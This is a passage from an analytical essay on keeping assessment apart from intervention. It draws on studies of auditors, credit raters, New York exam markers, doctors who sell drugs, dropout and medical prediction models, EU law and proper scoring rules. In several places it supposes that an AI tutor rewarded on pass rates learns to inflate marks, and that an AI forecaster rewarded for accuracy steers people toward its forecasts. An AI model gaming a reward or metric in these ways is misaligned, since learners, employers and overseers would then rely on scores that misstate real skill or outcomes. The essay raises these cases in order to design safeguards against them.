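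The package cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. The results cover only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might start to collude with the auditors they check.

The experiment made the auditor's income independent of the plant's approval. It did not separate assessment from advice, because auditors recommended pollution controls under both sets of terms, yet reports became far more truthful. This result supports changing who pays assessors more than it supports barring them from giving advice.

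A similar scheme for the tutor would assign examiners at random, pay them from a common fund and retest a fifth of the learners. Developers could run backchecks on an AI examiner too, but its training would need as much attention as its funding. A flat fee would stop the operator from profiting from extra passes, yet the model would still learn to produce them if its reward rose with the pass rate.

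### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay, and the largest ones charge the borrowers they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this affects the ratings. One of them, Strobl and Xia (2011), compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged the companies and an agency that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

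Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from pools of debt. The team that monitored these investments judged them more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued the ratings, so the agency could evidently have rated them better than it did. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

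Regulators have since addressed both how rating agencies are paid and the advice they give. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required payment up front, so an agency would no longer lose its whole fee for an unwelcome rating. In 2009 the SEC barred agencies from rating an investment after recommending how to structure it. Until then, an agency could tell a bank which changes would earn the top rating, much as a tutor can tell a learner which phrases earn marks.

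## Examiners who do not teach and diagnosticians who do not treat

Auditors and rating agencies depend on fees from the companies they judge. Teachers who mark exams usually have no such financial interest, yet for years teachers in New York City raised the scores of pupils who would otherwise have narrowly failed. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied how common this was, what stopped it and how it affected the pupils.

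### The New York Regents exams

High school pupils in New York State had to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. A standard diploma required 65 out of 100 in all five, while 55 was enough for a lower diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the pupil's school marked the papers, though not necessarily the pupil's own teacher. The papers included essays and other open questions, so markers had some discretion. In maths and science, the rules required a second marking of any paper that scored between 60 and 64, to check the score.

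No record showed which marks teachers had changed, so Dee and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of 1.6 million results between 2004 and 2010. In a large population, the number of pupils at each score should rise and fall smoothly. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the cutoffs of 55 and 65, then compared it with the actual numbers near them. Far fewer pupils than expected scored just below the cutoffs, and far more scored at or slightly above them. The difference implied that teachers had inflated about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all exams. City tests for younger pupils also had important cutoffs, but the state marked those tests centrally, and their scores showed no such jump.

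The second marking probably made inflation easier. Only papers that had narrowly failed were marked again, so it could correct marks that were too low but not marks that were slightly too high. In February 2011 newspapers reported the suspicious pattern, and in May the state banned second marking. In June 2012 about half of the city's high schools took part in a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites. A year later every school used this system. The table gives the share of near-miss scores that teachers inflated at the cutoff of 65.

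| Exam date and marking rules | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010: own school marks, second marking allowed | 73% | 62% |
| June 2011: own school marks, second marking banned | 17% | 13% |
| June 2012: outsiders mark in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| June 2013: outsiders mark everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The fall of about 80% in 2011 followed bad publicity as well as the ban, so the ban may not have caused all of it. The 2012 comparison is more convincing because the two groups of schools were similar and only one had outside markers. But no school tried outside marking while second marking was still allowed, so Dee and colleagues can't say whether outside marking alone would have ended the practice.

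### Inflation without a reward

Teachers do not seem to have inflated scores mainly to protect their schools. They inflated 60% of near-miss scores in 2001 and 2002, before federal and city authorities began judging schools partly on Regents results, and 42% between 2008 and 2010, when both did. The rate was also about the same at schools the city had graded D or F (43%) as at schools with an A or B (42%).

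Bonuses don't explain the inflation either. In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. Teachers there inflated 41% of near-miss scores, compared with 44% in schools without the offer. Teachers also inflated scores on exams that pupils didn't need for graduation.

The rate of inflation did depend on who was marking. Within a school, a subject with a high rate tended to keep it if the same teachers stayed, but not if they had all left. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers probably wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. They reached this explanation largely by ruling out others, and they had no data on individual markers, so it is plausible but not proven. Among pupils close to a cutoff, teachers were less likely to help those with poor behaviour records, and also less likely to help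 Black and Hispanic pupils.

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more truthful when the factories stopped paying them. New York's teachers inflated marks without any such payment. Separating teaching from examining is therefore useful even when everyone involved means well. Developers who train an AI tutor to be supportive could easily cause it to inflate marks too, even though it doesn't feel sorry for a learner who is two marks short.

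### Which pupils gained and which lost

Dee and colleagues estimated the effect on pupils by comparing those who scored close to 65 with those who scored safely above it, before and after the reforms. An inflated pass raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, though that estimate is much less certain, ranging from roughly zero to 20 points.

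These averages combine very different outcomes. Of every 100 pupils who failed because teachers had stopped inflating marks:

- about 50 retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated with a normal diploma
- about 23 never passed it, but would not have graduated anyway
- about 17 never passed it and missed a diploma that an inflated mark would have secured
- about 10 retook it, passed and went on to advanced courses that they would otherwise have skipped.

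The 10 who went further seem to have benefited from having to study the subject again. The effect came mainly from algebra, which later maths courses build on. Honest marking plainly hurt the 17 who lost a diploma. The researchers estimate that inflated marks had produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year in the city, but they couldn't measure whether the inflation had also made employers trust the diploma less.

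### Guiding a learner and certifying one

Teachers assess their pupils all day, and few people would suggest that an outsider should do it instead. Educators distinguish formative assessment, which guides what to teach next, from summative assessment, which records what someone has learned. Certification is summative assessment that other people rely on.

Suppose an AI tutor asks a question during a lesson and decides that the learner hasn't understood fractions. It has to respond at once, and it will judge better if it knows the learner's earlier mistakes. If it is wrong, the learner's next few answers will probably reveal the error. The tutor has little reason to overrate the learner, because the next exercise would then be too hard and the lesson would go badly. An outside examiner would add delay and expense without removing much bias.

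An employer may rely on a certificate for years and can't check it against the learner's next few answers. A teacher who wants the best for a learner has a reason to grade generously, because the learner benefits from a pass whether or not they have the skill. Exam systems therefore tend to separate certification from teaching but let teachers handle everyday assessment.

One test can both certify learners and guide their learning, since the difference lies in how people use the result. The Regents exam certified pupils, but for those who failed algebra and then mastered it, the result was also a good guide to what they still had to learn. But combining the purposes can spoil the guidance. If practice answers count towards the certificate, learners have a reason to game the practice and hide the mistakes the tutor needs to see.

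Schools don't consistently separate teaching from assessment. Dee and colleagues point out that teachers also award the course grades that count towards graduation and college admission, and expect some of the same inflation in those grades.

### When the expert also sells the remedy

An assessor can also have a reason to be too harsh. If the tutor's company sells extra lessons, it profits when the tutor finds that learners need them. Economists call such services credence goods, because the buyer must rely on the seller to say what they need and often can't check even afterwards. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment.

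The standard model comes from *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). A customer has either a minor or a major problem, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment solves only the minor problem, while an expensive treatment solves either. Overtreatment means selling the expensive treatment for a minor problem. The customer won't notice, because the problem goes away. Undertreatment means selling the cheap treatment for a major problem, and the customer will notice when the treatment fails.

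In the tutor's case, suppose that 70 of every 100 learners who fail a test need only a revision pack, which costs the company $20 to provide. The other 30 need a full course, which costs $100. Passing is worth $200 to each learner. These numbers are invented. Learners can tell which one they received, but not which one they needed. The company's margin is the price minus the cost.

| Price of pack | Price of course | Margin on pack | Margin on course | What the company recommends | Loss per 100 learners |
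|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $150 | $10 | $50 | The course for everyone | $5,600 |
| $60 | $110 | $40 | $10 | The pack for everyone | $3,600 |
| $50 | $130 | $30 | $30 | Whatever each learner needs | $0 |

When the course has the higher margin, 70 learners take a course that costs $80 more to provide than the pack they needed, which wastes $5,600. When the pack has the higher margin, 30 learners each miss a pass worth $200. Supplying the pack saves $80 per learner, so the net loss is $120 × 30, or $3,600. With equal margins, the company earns $3,000 from every 100 learners whatever it recommends, so it gains nothing by misleading them.

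Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that under certain conditions a seller will voluntarily set equal margins. Learners who see the prices can work out what the company will recommend, and they will pay less for a recommendation they can't trust. If the company has no competitors and testing is free, it can earn at most $100 per learner by selling everyone the course, $120 by selling everyone the pack, and $156 by setting equal margins and recommending honestly.

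The proof's conditions are demanding. To earn $156 from each learner, the company would have to charge $176 for the pack and $256 for the course. Learners might accept those prices before the test, when they don't know which product they need. But a learner who then hears that they need the course would pay $256 for a pass worth $200, and would refuse if they could. The proof therefore assumes that customers accept the treatment after the expert diagnoses them. It also assumes that customers are all alike and know what each treatment costs the seller.

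Laboratory markets have not matched the theory closely. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, letting customers see which treatment they received did little to improve the results, even though sellers should then have set equal margins and been honest. Making sellers liable for undertreatment worked much better. One proposed explanation is that equal margins only make a seller indifferent between honesty and dishonesty, so a little spite or envy is enough to make the seller dishonest. Macina and colleagues found that indifference was also a weak safeguard for a trained tutor whose reward did not depend on whether it gave away solutions.

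### What a separate diagnostician costs

Alternatively, someone who sells neither packs nor courses could test the learners for a fixed fee. This tester earns the same whatever the result, so the company's margins no longer bias the diagnosis. One drawback is that learners may pay for two tests. If the company has to test each learner again before it can teach them, separation is worthwhile only if the extra test costs less than the loss it prevents. That loss is $56 per learner with the more profitable course in the example.

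Balafoutas and Kerschbamer expect separation to work well for prescribing and selling drugs, because having one provider do both saves little. They expect it to work less well for car repairs and surgery. A mechanic who has taken an engine apart to find the fault has already done part of the repair, and a second mechanic would have to start again.

Combining the roles might also give the expert useful knowledge about the customer. In *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership*, Chen, Gertler and Yang looked for such benefits among doctors in Taiwan who owned pharmacies, and found none for patients with acute respiratory infections, diabetes or high blood pressure. The result may not apply to tutors, who get to know a learner over a whole term.

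Separation can also replace one kind of error with another. In a laboratory experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, participants played doctors and patients. When one doctor diagnosed and another treated, overtreatment fell by 26% but undertreatment rose by 19%. Overall efficiency rose by only 5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

A diagnostician on a flat fee may also be careless, since a thorough examination takes more effort and earns no more money. Bester and Dahm (2018), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis and Subjective Evaluation*, show that the right contract can solve this problem in theory, even if nobody can observe the effort. In an example with invented figures, a patient pays $30 in total for the cheap treatment. If it works, the diagnostician and the treating doctor receive $15 each. If it fails, the diagnostician receives $5 and the treating doctor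 $25.

The diagnostician now loses money by wrongly recommending the cheap treatment. The patient pays the same total whether or not the cheap treatment works, so they have no reason to lie about the result. The fee for recommending the expensive treatment must also be low enough that the diagnostician doesn't recommend it every time. But the treating doctor earns more when the cheap treatment fails, so someone must be able to check that the doctor provided it properly.

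All of these arrangements fail if the separate parties collude. If a pharmacist secretly shares profits with the doctor who sends the patients, the doctor has much the same incentive as one who owns the pharmacy.

### Doctors who sell medicines

Prescribing provides some of the best field evidence because many countries let doctors or hospitals profit from the drugs they prescribe. *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China* (2014) reports an experiment in which people posing as patients visited doctors, and a review, *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, gives the details. The doctors worked in Beijing hospitals that paid them a share of the pharmacy sales they generated, and the visitors described a viral throat infection that didn't call for antibiotics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 85% of visits when the visitor planned to buy the medicine at the hospital, but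 in only 14% when the visitor planned to buy it elsewhere. The experiment used young, healthy patients, so the effect may be smaller for people who are seriously ill.

Financial incentives can also affect details that patients barely notice. About 15% of general practices in England dispense medicines themselves, mainly to rural patients who live far from a pharmacy, for a fee of just over £2 per prescription. *Dispensing practices issue shorter prescription lengths compared with non-dispensing practices* (Holdroyd, Loftus and colleagues, 2026) examined seven drugs with fixed daily doses and found that prescriptions from dispensing practices were 18% to 26% shorter, after adjusting for patient and practice differences. A practice that prescribes one month's supply at a time instead of two collects six extra fees a year, or about £13 per drug.

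Holdroyd and colleagues also found that among dispensing practices, prescriptions were shorter where more patients were eligible to use the dispensary. This makes the fee a more likely cause, although a comparison of existing practices can't rule out other differences between them.

Taiwan tried to separate the two roles by banning doctors from owning pharmacies and dispensing drugs, but it exempted clinics that employed a licensed pharmacist on site. Chen, Gertler and Yang, in *Physician Ownership of Complementary Medical Services*, estimate that doctors prescribed 7.1% less where the ban applied. Total spending on drugs fell by only 2.1%, and the cost of primary care by 0.5%, because so many clinics already had a pharmacy or added one.

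China left the two roles together but removed the profit from drugs. Hospitals had been allowed to charge up to 15% more than the wholesale price, but under the new policy they had to sell drugs at cost. *Physician-Induced Demand* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2021) compared township health centres, which adopted the policy first, with county hospitals that adopted it a few years later. Drug spending at the health centres fell by 47% relative to the hospitals, but spending on other services rose by 32%, and patients' total bills hardly changed.

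The government fixed the prices of those other services, so the health centres must have provided more of them or switched to more expensive ones. Spending rose by about 35% for tests, bed fees and nursing, where doctors have a lot of discretion, but by only 7% for medical materials, where they have less. Removing the margin on drugs left the margins on everything else in place. A tutoring company that stopped profiting from courses but still made money on practice tests might likewise start telling its learners that they need more practice tests.

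## When the two roles should be kept apart, and what that costs

The best argument against separating assessment from intervention is that a forecast helps no one if nobody may act on it. Barring doctors from selling medicines doesn't create this problem, because they can still diagnose and treat patients. Schools predict which pupils will drop out so that staff can help them, and hospitals predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that doctors can treat it early. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should therefore treat a prediction system as a change of policy, and judge it by what happens to people as well as by its accuracy.

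Some systems do well by that standard. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Other systems predict well but may change very little.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin launched a system that estimates whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income, race and the size of the school. Staff can look up each pupil's score and risk label (low, moderate or high), and the state advises them to attend to the high-risk pupils first. About 11% of pupils are labeled high risk.

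Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the forecasts with outcomes for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, against 83% of those rated moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those rated high-risk. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.80, which means that if you picked at random one pupil who graduated and one who didn't, the system would have given the graduate the better score about 80% of the time.

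The system ranked pupils well, but its scores were much too pessimistic. Of the White pupils it gave about a 35% chance of graduating on time, about 80% did. One explanation, flattering to the system, is that its forecasts prompted staff to help these pupils, which made the forecasts wrong. Perdomo and colleagues say a high-risk label should have this effect.

Perdomo and colleagues tested the idea by comparing nearly identical pupils just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. The label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the true effect could be zero. The estimate covers only pupils near the cut-off, but even the top of that range is far below an error of 45 points, so most of the pessimism was probably a mistake in the model. They reported the same conclusions when they published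 the study at a conference in 2025.

The mistake mattered because it was larger for White pupils. Non-White pupils with the same 80% chance of graduating had scores of about 60%, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first. The label might also discourage pupils. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former Milwaukee pupil, Kennise Perry, objects that the system is "already labeling" children before they have had a chance. The 4.8-point estimate is the label's net effect, so it would include any discouragement.

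Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and facts about schools and districts predicted dropping out almost as well as the full model did. If extra help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, the state only has to find a group of such pupils, and it can do so by choosing schools. The researchers conclude that choosing schools would have helped as many pupils as using individual scores did, but they caution against applying the result to places unlike Wisconsin. In a case like this, a state could stop assessing individual pupils and still provide nearly all of the same help.

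### Medical forecasts that are accurate because they do harm

The Wisconsin labels may have done little good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a forecast can also do serious harm, and that the harm can make it appear more accurate. In the paper's main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to reserve the treatment for the patients with the best outlook. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and stops treating patients whose tumours grow fast. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

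Some invented numbers make the effect on accuracy visible. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

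The model's forecasts now separate survivors from non-survivors more clearly, because 20 more of the patients with a poor forecast have died. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would consider this a success.

A rising AUC can also be a good sign, depending on who gets the treatment and what the hospital did before. Suppose a hospital used to give extra care to nobody and now gives it to the patients at highest risk. The AUC falls if the care works, because those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, and rises if the care harms them. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove such rules for a simple setting, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds a single yes-or-no fact about each patient.

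Calibration is no better a guide. In the radiotherapy example, the model forecasts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and 30% survive, so a calibration check would flag the model. It would also flag a model whose warnings had saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then it has changed treatment only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. A calibrated model that improves anyone's treatment must therefore lose its calibration. These results come from theory and simulation, not patient data, so they don't show how often hospitals use such harmful models.

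A developer can avoid some of the confusion by forecasting each option separately. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, used the records of 4 million people in the UK to estimate the risk of heart disease with and without treatment. They had to avoid counting a treatment's benefit twice. If a patient's blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 after they start taking a drug, a model that uses the lower pressure and also subtracts the drug's full effect will underestimate the patient's risk. One of their solutions is to keep using the pressure from before treatment. An AI tutor could likewise forecast a learner's chance of passing with and without extra lessons, if its developers knew how much effect the lessons have.

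These are strong reasons not to grade a system on accuracy alone or to forbid anyone to act on its forecasts, but they don't show that a system can safely check its own results. The hospital can't tell from the model's record whether the model helps or harms patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen clinicians and withholds it from others, then compares how their patients fare. In that trial, the model still both assesses patients and influences their care, but the evidence about its effects comes from outside its own record.

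### Five questions

These studies and the evidence on auditors, examiners and doctors suggest five questions to ask before using one system both to assess people and to try to change them. No regulator or professional body has adopted these questions as a standard.

- Does the system or its owner gain if the score moves and the quality does not?
- How far can the system move people?
- Is there untouched evidence to check it against?
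- Do others use the score to grant rights, jobs or money?
- What help would people lose if the roles were separate?

A gain can be a fee or a training reward. In the radiotherapy example, a supplier whose hospital contract depended on the AUC would profit from the harm. It is reassuring if nobody gains, but this is weak evidence of safety, since New York's teachers inflated marks without being paid for it.

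Performative power measures how far a system can move people on average, so it can understate the system's influence on some of them. A chatbot that barely affects most users may strongly influence a few who are lonely or frightened.

Untouched evidence, meaning a criterion that neither the score nor the system has influenced, can be hard to find. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that determines who may have ECMO, a treatment that uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model excludes anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, which might include patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. Because these patients no longer get ECMO, more of them die, and the deaths seem to confirm the forecast. If ECMO machines improve enough that such patients could survive, nobody finds out.

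The difficulty remains even when the forecast changes no outcome. Doctors may withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, but they can't know that. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts this as a self-fulfilling prophecy too, because withdrawing treatment prevents doctors from learning whether they were right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes that an AI system should give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, and should look for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This leaves fewer cases to learn from, and the patients doctors chose to treat anyway may have been unusually strong.

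The question about rights, jobs and money separates everyday feedback from certification, where mistakes are harder to correct.

How much help people would lose depends on what the designer separates. Students would lose much less if an AI tutor could no longer issue certificates than if it were forbidden to notice mistakes. So it makes sense to look for the narrowest separation that removes the problem before considering a ban.

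The answers can't simply be added up, because some matter only in combination. If nobody outside relies on the score and nobody gains by changing it, the roles can stay together. If others do rely on it and someone gains by changing it, a separate assessor should produce the score they rely on, unless evidence the system hasn't influenced arrives often enough to reveal any change. If the system can also influence people strongly and no such evidence exists, the combination should be barred for that use, even if some help is lost. Where separation would destroy the help itself, as it would if nobody were allowed to act on a warning, it is better to keep the roles together and put the effort into checks.

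### A tutor, a hospital and a chatbot

The table gives short answers for the certifying tutor, a hospital system that warns staff about sepsis, and a chatbot that detects when its user is in distress.

| | Certifying tutor | Sepsis warning | Chatbot and distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains if only the score moves? | The owner, if fees or rewards rise with passes | Perhaps a supplier judged on accuracy | The owner, if falling distress readings count as success |
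| How far can it move people? | Far, over a whole course | Far, through the staff | Far, for some users |
| Is there untouched evidence? | Yes, an outside exam | Yes, if some staff work without the warning | Very little |
| Do others rely on the score? | Employers do | No, if it only adds care | No, if the estimate stays in the conversation |
| What help would separation cost? | Little, if only the certificate moves | Nearly all | Nearly all |
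| Verdict | Separate the certificate | Allow with checks | Allow in the conversation with checks, and bar other uses |

The tutor should keep judging its learners from minute to minute, but someone else should decide who gets the certificate. An outside exam is worth the money if it costs less than the losses it prevents. In the opening example, when scores rose without any gain in skill, 70 more of the 1,000 learners passed without the skill. If each of them costs an employer $2,000 in wasted wages and retraining (an invented figure), the loss is $140,000, or $140 per learner. The exam would be worth up to $140 per learner if it prevented all of that loss, and up to $70 if it prevented half.

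An outside examiner also lacks the tutor's knowledge of the learner, so some skilled learners will fail because they had a bad day. Retakes can make up for much of this. If nobody will pay for an outside exam, the tutor can still teach the course and record who completed it, but it shouldn't certify skill.

For the sepsis warning, separation in the ordinary sense would be pointless. The danger is that a useless or harmful system stays in place because nobody has checked it properly. Liu and colleagues report that in outside tests the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the study behind these figures as one to reconsider, because even a helpful warning can lose accuracy. Only comparing patients' outcomes can settle whether a hospital should keep such a system.

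That comparison can mislead if the trial changes how people respond to the AI. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss an experiment in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a computer's risk score for defendants in even-numbered cases only. A judge who sees the score in half the cases might ignore it to treat all defendants consistently, but might follow it if it came with every case. The trial would then understate the score's effect in normal use. Raji and Liu also model people who stop responding when a system raises too many alarms or makes too many visible mistakes. A hospital testing an alarm would therefore need to randomise whole wards or clinicians instead of individual patients, and set the alarm as sensitively as it plans to later.

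The conclusion about hospitals changes if they use the forecast to refuse care. A patient whose score rules out ECMO loses a treatment that might have saved their life, and if they die, their death will seem to justify the refusal. The hospital should leave that decision to doctors who can overrule the score, and should check the score's accuracy on patients at hospitals that don't use it.

The chatbot is the hardest of the three. It has to respond at once to a user who mentions suicide, so it can't wait for a separate assessor. If its owner measures success by how often signs of distress disappear from later messages, the result is ambiguous. The user might feel better, or might have learned that mentioning suicide brings a stock reply and a telephone number. The owner usually can't tell which, because it seldom finds out what happened to the user. Outside clinicians could read a sample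 of conversations, and willing users could answer a survey run by someone else, but people in the worst state are probably the least likely to answer.

With so little evidence, it is safest to limit how the estimate of distress is used. It can shape the chatbot's reply, but it shouldn't guide advertising or attempts to keep the user talking, and it shouldn't reach an insurer or employer. An alert to a friend or relative is an intermediate case, because another person will act on it. OpenAI has trained staff decide whether to send one, which is a sensible partial separation. This verdict is less secure than the other two. If good evidence showed that such chatbots often make distressed users worse, the case for combining the two roles would no longer hold.

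### What European law covers

European law already deals with several of the same concerns through the AI Act, passed in 2024, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's older privacy law. The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others that it classes as high-risk, but some of its rules are not yet in force. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed the main high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

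| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on automated decisions | May 2018 |
| AI Act bans on harmful manipulation, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act rules for high-risk uses in education, employment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on social scoring applies when an AI system rates people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the rating leads to them being treated worse, either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. The rating needn't be the only cause of the treatment. An employer who asks for a relevant certificate wouldn't break this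 rule, but a landlord who refused tenants because of a tutor's notes on their study habits might. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal. The Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement of the ban at the time of writing.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, also lists "harmful AI-based manipulation and deception" and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities as banned practices. These bans apply to intervention, whether or not the system scores anyone. A chatbot that used a person's distress to talk them into something damaging could well violate the bans. A tutor that leaks exam questions to grateful learners is a much less obvious case. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, and the Act treats emotion recognition as a branch of biometrics, which concerns features such as faces and voices. A general chatbot that infers distress from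 typed messages therefore probably falls outside it.

For the tutor, the important rules are those on high-risk uses in education. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) rely on the distinction between formative and summative assessment. A tutoring system is not high-risk if it only gives feedback and adjusts the difficulty of exercises, but it is if its marks count towards a final grade. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* applies this to a learning assistant that mainly coaches students but also writes a report at the end of each unit. If teachers use the reports when they set grades, the assistant is high-risk. This test is close to asking whether others rely on the score, and it gives the same answer for everyday tutoring.

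The draft is less clear about a tutor that people use by choice, outside any school. Such a tutor would be high-risk only if it led to a "credential, certification, or a form of validation recognised by the relevant public authorities". If certificates also need official recognition, a technology company's own certificate might escape the rules even though employers routinely relied on it. But Media & Learning (2026) explains that the rules for educational institutions extend to non-formal ones such as adult education, so the company's course might itself count as an institution.

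The rules for employment draw a similar line. The European Commission's *Employment* classifies a system as high-risk if it scores workers and gives the best shifts to those with the highest scores, or if it suspends teachers on an online tutoring platform when their ratings stay below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. A system that assesses employees' progress in voluntary training is not high-risk if only the employee sees the feedback. Coaching software that also shows the scores to supervisors would probably be high-risk, because it monitors workers and can affect their appraisals.

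A company can't avoid these rules just by splitting its product into separate systems. The draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and the same applies to groups of AI agents that work together. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself change the classification. But a component stays outside the rules if it is "genuinely separable" and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose, so a tutor that passed no information to the examiner might avoid obligations that a combined system would have to meet. If the final guidelines keep this wording, companies will have a modest incentive, but no obligation, to stop information from passing between the two.

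The EU's highest court addressed another way to escape responsibility in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay and passes it to lenders. If only the lender decides, the agency can claim that the GDPR's limits on automated decisions don't apply to it, while the lender may not know how the score was calculated. As Future of Privacy Forum explains, the court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make or end a contract. In a later case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind such a score.

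By the same reasoning, an outside examiner whose result largely settled who got a job might have to answer for that result as a decision. Otherwise, dividing assessment and intervention between two organisations could let each blame the other. The ruling also leaves arrangements like SCHUFA's in place. It makes the assessor responsible to the people it scores, whether or not it also advises them.

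These rules restrict harmful influence, unfair uses of scores, and important decisions that depend on AI, but none of them treats combining assessment with intervention as a problem in itself. An AI tutor that certifies its pupils could comply with all of them while grading the same pupils it taught. They contain nothing like the American rule that stops auditors from checking their own work.

The Commission's draft also says that the requirements for high-risk systems should ensure that they "perform accurately and as intended". A regulator who took accuracy to mean a close match between forecasts and results could approve a system that had steered people towards its forecasts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues have the same worry about medical regulators in the United States and Europe, whose plans for monitoring AI after its release focus on how well it predicts. The radiotherapy model would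 have passed that kind of check on its AUC, which rose after the hospital started using it.

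## Rewarding the assessor for accuracy but not for influence

Rewarding a system for accurate forecasts can encourage it to steer people. Economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to reward accuracy without also rewarding the system for making people easier to predict. Several methods work in theory, but each depends on a condition that a school or company may find hard to meet.

### Proper scoring rules

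A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe, and strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse. Some natural formulas are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that a learner has a 60% chance of passing, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). A forecast of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.48, but a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.4, so the forecaster expects a better score from exaggerating.

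Squaring the gap fixes this. For a true chance *p* and a forecast *q*, the expected squared loss is again *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². A forecaster who can't affect *p* controls only the second term, which is zero when the forecast is honest. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

Developers now train language models with such rules. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different strictly proper rule in each of five runs. On 965 new questions, training with squared loss cut the model's average squared loss from 0.186 to 0.165. The logarithmic score gave the best calibration, cutting the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies from 0.110 to 0.043. A rule that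 puts most of its weight on forecasts near 0.5 reduced that gap only to 0.095. Rules that reward honesty equally in theory can therefore produce different forecasters in practice, although the main comparison used only one training run per rule.

The events in that experiment had already happened, so the model's forecasts couldn't affect them. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses squared loss to train agents on live events, which forecasts can affect if anyone acts on them before the results come in. People want a tutor's forecasts in order to act on them. Once a forecaster can change *p*, the loss rewards it for pushing *p* toward 0 or 1, because that shrinks the first part of the loss, *p*(1 − *p*).

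### A forecast that can't be right

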